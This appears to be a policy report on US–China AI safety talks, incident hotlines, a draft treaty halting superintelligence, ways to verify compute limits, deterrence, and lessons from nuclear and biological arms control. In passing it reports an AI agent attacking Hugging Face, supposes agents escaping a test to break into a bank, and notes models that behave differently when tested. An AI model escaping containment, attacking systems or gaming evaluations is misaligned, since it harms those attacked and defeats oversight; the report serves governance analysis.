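Neither passage defines an incident, names the officials who would use the channel, or sets a deadline for reporting. Both commit the governments to exchange views, which they could do for years without changing how any company develops AI. The American side wants the commitments to stay this limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump had posted on the morning of the talks that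 he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

Xi's public position was different. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports him as saying that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, keep it under human control, and draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". The last point was presumably aimed at American export controls, which he wanted Trump to loosen.

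### What they only said in November

On 11 November, Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted Bessent as saying that the US-China AI dialogue had been launched (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later. That day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Thorbecke argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

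China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not present this as a joint commitment, and it does not mention the September dialogue or the incident channel.

The agreement on military AI is even less well documented. Bessent announced it in a television interview on 20 November, and no written statement from the talks contains it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways that don't quite match. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation"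 should start without a human involved.

A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle on its own would break the first version but perhaps not the others. All three also leave open what counts as being involved. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute on a computer's advice is involved in some sense. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

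The Lima statement was also short and had no means of enforcement, but both governments published it, so either can cite it to the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be a small advance on Shenzhen if the same sentence on military AI appeared in both governments' accounts of that meeting.

### What an incident channel can do

Some commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The original hotline was a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, so that Moscow would not mistake them for preparations to attack.

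An AI channel could prevent the same kind of mistake. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. China might take this for an attack by the US government. The US could use the channel to explain promptly what had happened and share technical details that would help the bank stop the agents. China could do the same if the agents were Chinese.

But a government can report only what it knows. This is less of a problem with nuclear missiles, because governments own them and usually know where they are. In the five days before OpenAI admitted that its agent had attacked Hugging Face, Washington would have had little to tell Beijing over a hotline. Domestic reporting rules would shorten such delays only if their deadlines were much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

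The channel also cannot show whether a message is true. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could call it an accident, and the other side would have to judge the claim from its own intelligence. The channel does not oblige anyone to use it, either. The Soviet Union and the United States partly addressed this problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents, but the September texts contain no such duty.

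China and the United States have had trouble with hotlines before. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. A channel for AI incidents would probably work better if technical staff routinely used it for small incidents, because they would then know each other and have agreed on terms before a serious incident occurred.

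### Whether progress has to wait for a crisis

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British think tank Chatham House, concluded that rapid progress might become possible only once the harm from inaction had become too great to ignore. They argue that a visible disaster might overcome the present conflict of interests, because it would weaken the people who normally block an agreement, but that better summits and clearer principles cannot.

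The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 fits their argument. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others that a nuclear accident could affect. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks. But crises do not reliably produce good rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues use COVID-19 as a warning of this. Governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, by which time the United States was leaving the World Health Organization.

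The difference, in their view, depends partly on what exists beforehand. They find that responses work best when governments can use institutions, experts and monitoring systems that are already in place. The opportunity is also short, because attention moves on and the old interests recover. They therefore recommend several preparations:

- Draft treaties in separate parts that governments can adopt quickly, including agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks.
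- Give AI safety institutes a formal role and enough money to respond to a crisis, with the conditions for using emergency powers set in advance.
- Build technical tools for an emergency, such as procedures for shutting down a model.
- Set up diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts, and improve the flow of information from companies to governments.

The events of 2026 partly support this view. Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the dialogue did not need a crisis to begin. The attack may have helped bring about the proposal for an incident channel, which came two months later. If so, a moderate shock was enough to produce that proposal, but no limits on the development that caused the incidents.

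The Chinese researcher Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation on safety should continue alongside competition. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing security centre where Xiao is deputy director, also recommend Track Two dialogue, meaning unofficial talks among scholars, think tanks and retired officers. These talks can continue when governments are not speaking, and any consensus among the experts can later support official negotiations. The researchers consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so they recommend that the two sides look for red lines on military AI that both could accept.

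Steady exchange between China and the US has a weak record, but the two governments have hardly tried it. They held one meeting in Geneva, followed by a gap of more than two years. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That will require officials who stay in their posts and meet between summits.

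Chatham House and the Tsinghua researchers agree on most of what governments should do now, since Chatham House's preparations include the expert networks that the researchers want. They disagree about whether such work can produce binding limits without a disaster. Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan if the first serious loss of control could be irreversible, or if each country blamed the other for it. Technical exchange is useful in either case, because if the two countries had already agreed on what counts as an incident and how to test a model, they could start negotiating limits within days of a crisis, or without one if their leaders changed their minds.

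## How a binding international agreement would be checked and enforced

If the American and Chinese governments did negotiate limits on AI, they could consider three agreements that Amodei ranks by difficulty. ABC News reports that he thinks the most feasible is a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argues that countries would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares this with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

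The harder agreements also need more checking. Few governments want private citizens to make biological weapons, so most would have their own reasons to honour a ban. Shared testing works only if each country submits the model it really uses. To enforce a speed limit, inspectors would have to judge how much of a company's research AI is doing, which is difficult to measure even from inside the company and much harder than counting missiles.

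### Institutions, joint projects and a halt

In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described four international institutions that could share the work of governing advanced AI:

- A commission would build expert agreement on the risks and opportunities.
- A governance organisation would set standards, help countries to apply them and perhaps check compliance.
- A partnership between governments and companies would spread access to advanced AI.
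- A safety project would give leading researchers the compute and the access to models that they need.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel already do much of the commission's job, and China's new organisation aims to spread access to AI, but nobody yet does the checking that a binding agreement would require.

A joint development project would move frontier research into one laboratory that several governments control. In the strictest version, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, a multinational consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. This would end the race between its members and give inspectors a simple rule that any large training run elsewhere is a violation. However, the members would have to share their best methods with their rivals, and everyone's safety would depend on how one laboratory behaved.

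Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence. One alternative it suggests is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

The most ambitious design is a halt to the development of superintelligence. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, but a halt would in one respect be easier to check than his speed limit. Any large training run that inspectors found would be a violation, whereas a speed limit would require them to work out what the run was for and how much of the work AI had done.

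### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a halt, with 15 articles drafted in treaty language. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers have long argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They concede that the political will to adopt the articles does not yet exist.

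The United States and China would lead the treaty and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would handle inspections and propose changes to the rules. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

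The treaty would limit the number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
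| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the training compute threshold in California's law. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the permitted amount. The Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could reach the limit in about nine hours.

To enforce these limits, each country would have to find its AI chips. Within 120 days, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

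The deadline looks too short by their own estimates. They expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 100 by about day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 12 days.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales to other countries would be denied by default. The treaty would also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips, because progress in any of these would weaken the limits on compute. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

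The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment research has had years of success, experts agree on which methods work, and governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Development could then resume in a globally monitored project. Any amendment would need consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an end to the halt.

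A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply.

Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route in six stages:

1. The two presidents make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start to track chips.
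2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. The governments negotiate limits and try out ways to check them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to solve alignment, while governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Countries build superintelligence safely.

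The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 roughly fits the second stage, but they have not made the promises in the first stage.

### Two weaknesses in the draft

A member that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the other side had not declared. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement itself. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their own spies and satellites, but the formal procedure would be weakest against the two countries that matter most.

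The draft also became outdated quickly. It restricts training new models but lets people keep using existing ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough that using them would bring superintelligence much closer. By summer 2026, OpenAI was relying heavily on AI agents in its research. If the treaty took effect today, inspectors would also have to check how existing models were being used, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more difficult and more invasive.

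### Checking chips and tests

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could check three claims about each other's AI. It assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection.

| Claim to check | Feasible soon | Needs research | How it could miss a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
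| Where the chips are | Registers, inspections, cameras, tracking from the factory | Chips that can securely prove where they are | The owner hides chips before the count or fakes their location |
| Known chips are not doing a large training run | Switching chips off; slowing the links between groups of chips | A data centre both sides trust; secure monitors attached to chips | The developer splits the run across many sites or disguises it as ordinary use |
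| Test results are genuine | Direct access to the model; basic secure hardware | Hardware that can resist a state; better tests | The developer submits a different model, or the model behaves differently during tests |

New chips are the easiest to locate, because the most advanced ones come from fewer than 20 factories. Nobody has a complete list of the millions of older chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres, which can look like other industrial buildings from above. In later work on the draft treaty, Scher is more hopeful about finding large sites, and suggests that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips.

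A chip could also help to prove its location. A server in a known place sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow this down. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but if its owner can extract the key, another machine can answer in its place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this method was at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and expected them to take another two to five years.

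An operator could show that known chips are not training a large model by keeping a record of every job and letting inspectors check it. The record has to be nearly complete. For example, 10,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed can perform about 10^25 operations in a month, so a banned run of 10^24 would take up a tenth of the month's work. If the operator spread the run over a year, it would take up 0.8% of the year's work, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time to rule it out.

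Inspectors could check the record by repeating some of the jobs. If 0.8% of the entries were false, and repeating a job always exposed a false entry, a random sample of 100 jobs would have a 55% chance of exposing at least one, and a sample of 300 would have a 91% chance. Repeating that many jobs is manageable, but it would be difficult to find a site that both sides trusted not to leak their code and model weights.

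A simpler method is to slow the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, but when they answer users' questions, they mostly need to send text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of about 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Scher and Thiergart think that existing technology could do this with small changes, and inspectors would need cameras and physical access but not access to code. But the limits could interfere with legitimate work with images and video, and researchers may find ways to train models with less communication. Measuring power use alone would be less reliable, because an operator willing to train more slowly could disguise training as ordinary use.

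When inspectors test a foreign model, the developer does not want to reveal the weights, and the inspectors may not want to reveal the tests. A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a chip, could run only code that both sides had approved and keep each side's sensitive data hidden from the other. Inspectors could also use it to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Current chips may not withstand attacks by a capable state. Even with perfect security, tests can miss dangerous abilities.

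Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart examine need years of development. They argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so governments could start sooner if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres. China is unlikely to agree, given its objections to outside access. The United States might also refuse to let Chinese inspectors into sites that do military work. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but those are the sites where a rival would have most reason to suspect cheating.

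### Why research is harder to watch

Developing a new idea for training AI may take far less hardware than a large training run, which needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models of 2024 took less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. The draft treaty would not require owners to declare one, because its threshold is twice as high.

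However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale. If it used a declared data centre, inspectors could examine its training code for methods that nobody had published or approved. They would miss the work if the laboratory had its own large, undeclared data centre.

Governments could also watch the researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to interview regularly. A ban would also deter many companies and investors. He guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

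People are also the most likely to reveal a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. These incentives would work less well if AI did most of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people. Copies of an AI system are also harder to find than human experts, especially if the copies can run on ordinary computers.

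Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Eight mainly target secret projects, and he considers whistleblowers and traditional spying the most effective of these. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Of these, he favours automatic checks, in which an AI system reads a company's code and reports to inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code, and that the AI system was competent, hard to fool and not helping to hide a violation. The remaining measures monitor how declared chips are used or keep powerful models and methods from spreading.

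Secret data centres are the hardest problem in Scher's analysis. A government running one has to hide both people and chips while human experts are essential, but only the chips once AI can do the research. A treaty would therefore be easier to check if governments agreed on it before AI research became fully automated. Amodei's speed limit faces the same difficulty, and checking it is further complicated because companies could legally continue some automated research.

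The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the new US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical skills for verification. Governments could do this without agreeing to any limits, and they would then know much sooner which limits they could check.

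### Why a state would join and stay

No court can make a powerful country join a treaty. The economist Barrett therefore studies self-enforcing treaties, in which each member does better by staying than by leaving. The other members' threats to punish a country that leaves must be believable, so carrying them out must not hurt those members more than letting the country go unpunished would.

Suppose ten countries could each build dangerous AI, and they agree to hold back. Each country that holds back loses 5 units of benefit but makes all ten safer, which is worth 2 units to each of them. If they all hold back, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. A country that leaves the agreement while the others stay gets 9 × 2 = 18, so every member has an incentive to leave.

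A smaller treaty can be stable. If three countries hold back, each gets 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. If one of them left, the other two would get −1 each by continuing, so they would give up too and all three would get 0. All three therefore stay. The other seven get 6 each without holding back, and none of them wants to join, because a fourth member would get only 4 × 2 − 5 = 3. The ten countries gain 45 in total, compared with 150 if they had all held back. Barrett found a similar pattern in his models of environmental treaties, which often attract few members when cooperation would be most valuable.

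Now suppose that members refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and that an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that refuses. If every country had joined the treaty, one that left would gain 3 but lose 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, so none would leave. An outsider would want to join once at least seven others had joined. The treaty could be written to take effect only after eight countries had ratified it, so that no country had to hold back before enough others had joined. The example ignores what members lose by giving up chip sales.

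Which countries join early matters more than how many do, because a few countries make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands joined first, their refusal to sell to countries outside the agreement would hurt those countries from the start.

Scher and colleagues use the same incentive. Members could buy and operate AI chips under supervision, while other countries would struggle to get them. China might gain a lot from this, because its companies could probably buy the Nvidia chips they cannot buy now because of American export controls. China would have less reason to join if it expected to make equally good chips soon. The United States would give up its lead in AI, so its main gain would have to come from China's restraint.

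Chip sales could do little to keep the United States in the treaty. Suppose only the two countries are involved, and each loses 5 units of benefit a year by holding back, while each one's restraint gives both countries 4 units a year. If both comply, each gets 3 a year. A country that cheats gets 4 a year until the other finds out, after which the treaty collapses and both get 0. Over five years, a country gets 15 if both comply, so it gains more by cheating only if the cheating stays secret for more than three years and nine months.

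In this example, inspections that usually caught a cheat within a year would be more than enough, but they would be far too slow if a year of secret work could produce a decisive lead worth, say, 20. A treaty therefore needs checks that detect cheating before the cheat can benefit from it, and recursive self-improvement could leave very little time to do so.

### Sanctions and chip denial

If a country broke the treaty, the others would probably begin with diplomatic pressure, trade sanctions and visa bans. These measures can be reversed if they turn out to be a mistake. But they take time to work, and large economies can often withstand them. Sanctions on China would be expensive for every country that trades with it, so a threat to keep them up for years might not be believable.

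Members could also stop selling chips to the offender. This would limit the growth of its AI industry, but its existing chips would keep working for several years. To address this, the draft treaty would keep chips in a limited number of known places, where other countries could disable them more easily. Scher and colleagues also mention, but leave out of their treaty text, devices that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. These devices would make a threat quicker to carry out, but either country might fear that hackers would use them, or that the other country would do so during an unrelated dispute.

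As a last resort, the draft lets members take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The country that acts must explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop when the danger has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate if that country meets these conditions. A member can act without the Executive Council's approval, but the Council reviews the action afterwards.

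The draft would allow such attacks even on countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues defend this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a country to strike first. A country that has not signed the treaty has also not promised not to retaliate.

### Deterrence without a treaty

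In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't require a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because each country expects this, it has less reason to try.

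The threats would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage to open attacks on AI facilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a form of this deterrence already exists, because a major power would be unlikely to do nothing while a rival built a system that could overpower it. They want governments to make the threats clearer and more stable. They also want countries to cooperate to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, whom deterrence may not restrain.

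Countries can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project without trusting each other or agreeing on a text. The threat could also make a treaty more appealing, since a government that expects sabotage gains less by refusing to sign. But a country has to be able to tell when a rival is close to a dangerous advantage and stop the project without starting a war.

Detection is difficult because dangerous progress may not be visible from outside. A satellite can show that a data centre is growing, but not that researchers have found a much better training method. Recursive self-improvement could take place in existing buildings, on chips that the rival already knew about. Spies inside the project might notice it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can also fairly reply that deterrence works without certain detection if the likely punishment is severe enough. But the same uncertainty could lead a country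 to attack a harmless project.

Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is running a dangerous project. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of the years when there is such a project and in 5% of the years when there isn't. In any year, the chance of a correct alarm is 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%. Almost three in four alarms would be false, even though the agencies would be correct in about 95% of years.

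If a false alarm led one nuclear power to attack another's data centres, the result could be disastrous. The country under attack might not believe that the strikes would stop there, especially if its military also used those sites. It might retaliate elsewhere, and each government could see its own response as limited and the other's as an escalation. Covert sabotage could also lead to escalation if the victim blamed the wrong country, or if a country mistook an accident for an attack.

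The threat of sabotage could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. A government that expects an attack has reason to hide its projects, spread them over many sites, or finish them before anyone can stop them. A successful attack might delay a project by only a few months, because the developer could still have copies of the weights and staff who know how to rebuild the system. Its rivals would then have to attack again or accept the result.

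Inspections would make deterrence less dangerous by reducing false alarms. If they cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 5% to 0.5%, nearly four in five alarms would be real. Better inspections could also let a government that had built nothing dangerous prove it before anyone attacked.

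## What earlier treaties on dangerous technologies achieved

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have tested the effects of very few. The broadest assessment so far is *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They looked for every quantitative study of treaties between more than two countries. They narrowed 24,096 records to 224 studies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine statistically.

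The studies measured different things, from child labour to trade, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but not how large it is. Trade and finance treaties mostly had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman note in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour.

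Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Oversight, transparency and complaint procedures made no measurable difference. This looks bad for an AI treaty that relies on inspections, but the evidence is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement provisions, and both were environmental. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, as Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*

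Countries also choose which treaties to join, which can distort estimates of a treaty's effect. A human rights treaty may look harmful because repressive governments sign it for diplomatic credit, and a weapons ban may look effective because the countries that signed it never wanted the weapon. In the study, treaties with fewer members seemed to work better, which is mildly encouraging for an agreement led by the United States and China. But the study left out treaties between only two countries, including the main US–Soviet missile agreements, so individual cases are a better guide to what an AI treaty might achieve.

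### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no country could veto.

The order of steps in the American plan favoured the United States. The plan started with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The United States could therefore have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn. The Soviet Union proposed that disarmament come first, with every country destroying its bombs within three months and punishing its own violators. In December ten countries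 voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto, and the authority was never created.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials also expected the United States to keep its lead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. But two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

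Baruch fought hard to abolish the veto, but critics at the time thought the veto hardly mattered. They reasoned that a serious violation would end cooperation at the UN anyway, and other countries would then do whatever they thought necessary. If the critics were right, the American and Chinese vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty may also matter less than they seem.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

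The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. More than 190 countries have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea left three years before its first test in 2006.

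President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today, though the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may not be the reason. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In the most careful study, Fuhrmann and Lupu compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated a 1.14% chance each year that a member would pursue nuclear weapons, against 6.65% for a non-member. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so even this method cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from what its members already wanted.

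Inspectors have missed important projects. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq, an NPT member, turned out to have a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the agency responded by looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones. It also wrote a stricter inspection agreement, which 133 countries had accepted by the time of the analysis. The agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

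The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, but it reports them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) traces how this worked with Iran. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, inspectors confirmed violations, and sanctions led to a deal in 2015 that limited the programme. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying.

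The United States and Israel have since attacked Iranian sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Disputes over Iran then helped prevent agreement at the treaty's 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without one, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. A government deciding whether to admit AI inspectors might conclude from the attacks that inspections would not protect it.

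The NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed partly because it let the strongest countries keep their weapons. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, had surprised both superpowers and given them a reason to work together. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see the benefits of collective restraint. The United States and China could more easily agree to keep other countries away from frontier AI, but that would not slow the race between them.

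### Missile limits

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. Each government counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. But the agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on training compute has the same weakness if developers can improve their algorithms instead.

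Later treaties counted warheads and added inspections. Under START I, signed in 1991, foreign inspectors stayed at certain missile sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Its successor, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It also provided for 18 inspections and two exchanges of data each year (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*).

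The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them in the mid-1980s. The United States and Russia now have somewhat over 10,000. The end of the Cold War explains part of this reduction, but the treaties also let each side confirm through inspections that the other was cutting its arsenal. These inspections depended on political relations. Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026, leaving strategic nuclear weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *The Aftermath*.

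China was never part of these agreements. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States, and so has less reason to accept limits. The leaders of the three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control talks.

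Amodei compares his speed limit on AI to these missile caps. The caps worked because each country already had enough weapons to deter the other, so a few hundred more would have added little, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *Nukes Without Limits*. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power. If they are right, a government would give up much more by slowing its AI research than by stopping at 1,550 warheads.

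### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but has no inspectors. Members share information voluntarily and settle suspicions by consulting each other. Nearly every country has joined, though Israel has not.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, partly inside laboratories presented as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site. They learned the scale of the programme only when scientists began to defect in 1989 and Russia's president admitted to it in 1992.

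The United States ended its offensive germ weapons programme in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Soviet leaders evidently still thought germ weapons were worth having. A weapon's low military value therefore protects a treaty against it only if every important government agrees that the value is low.

Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected their proposal in 2001, partly because inspectors might expose companies' confidential information. AI companies have the same concern, and Anthropic has redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

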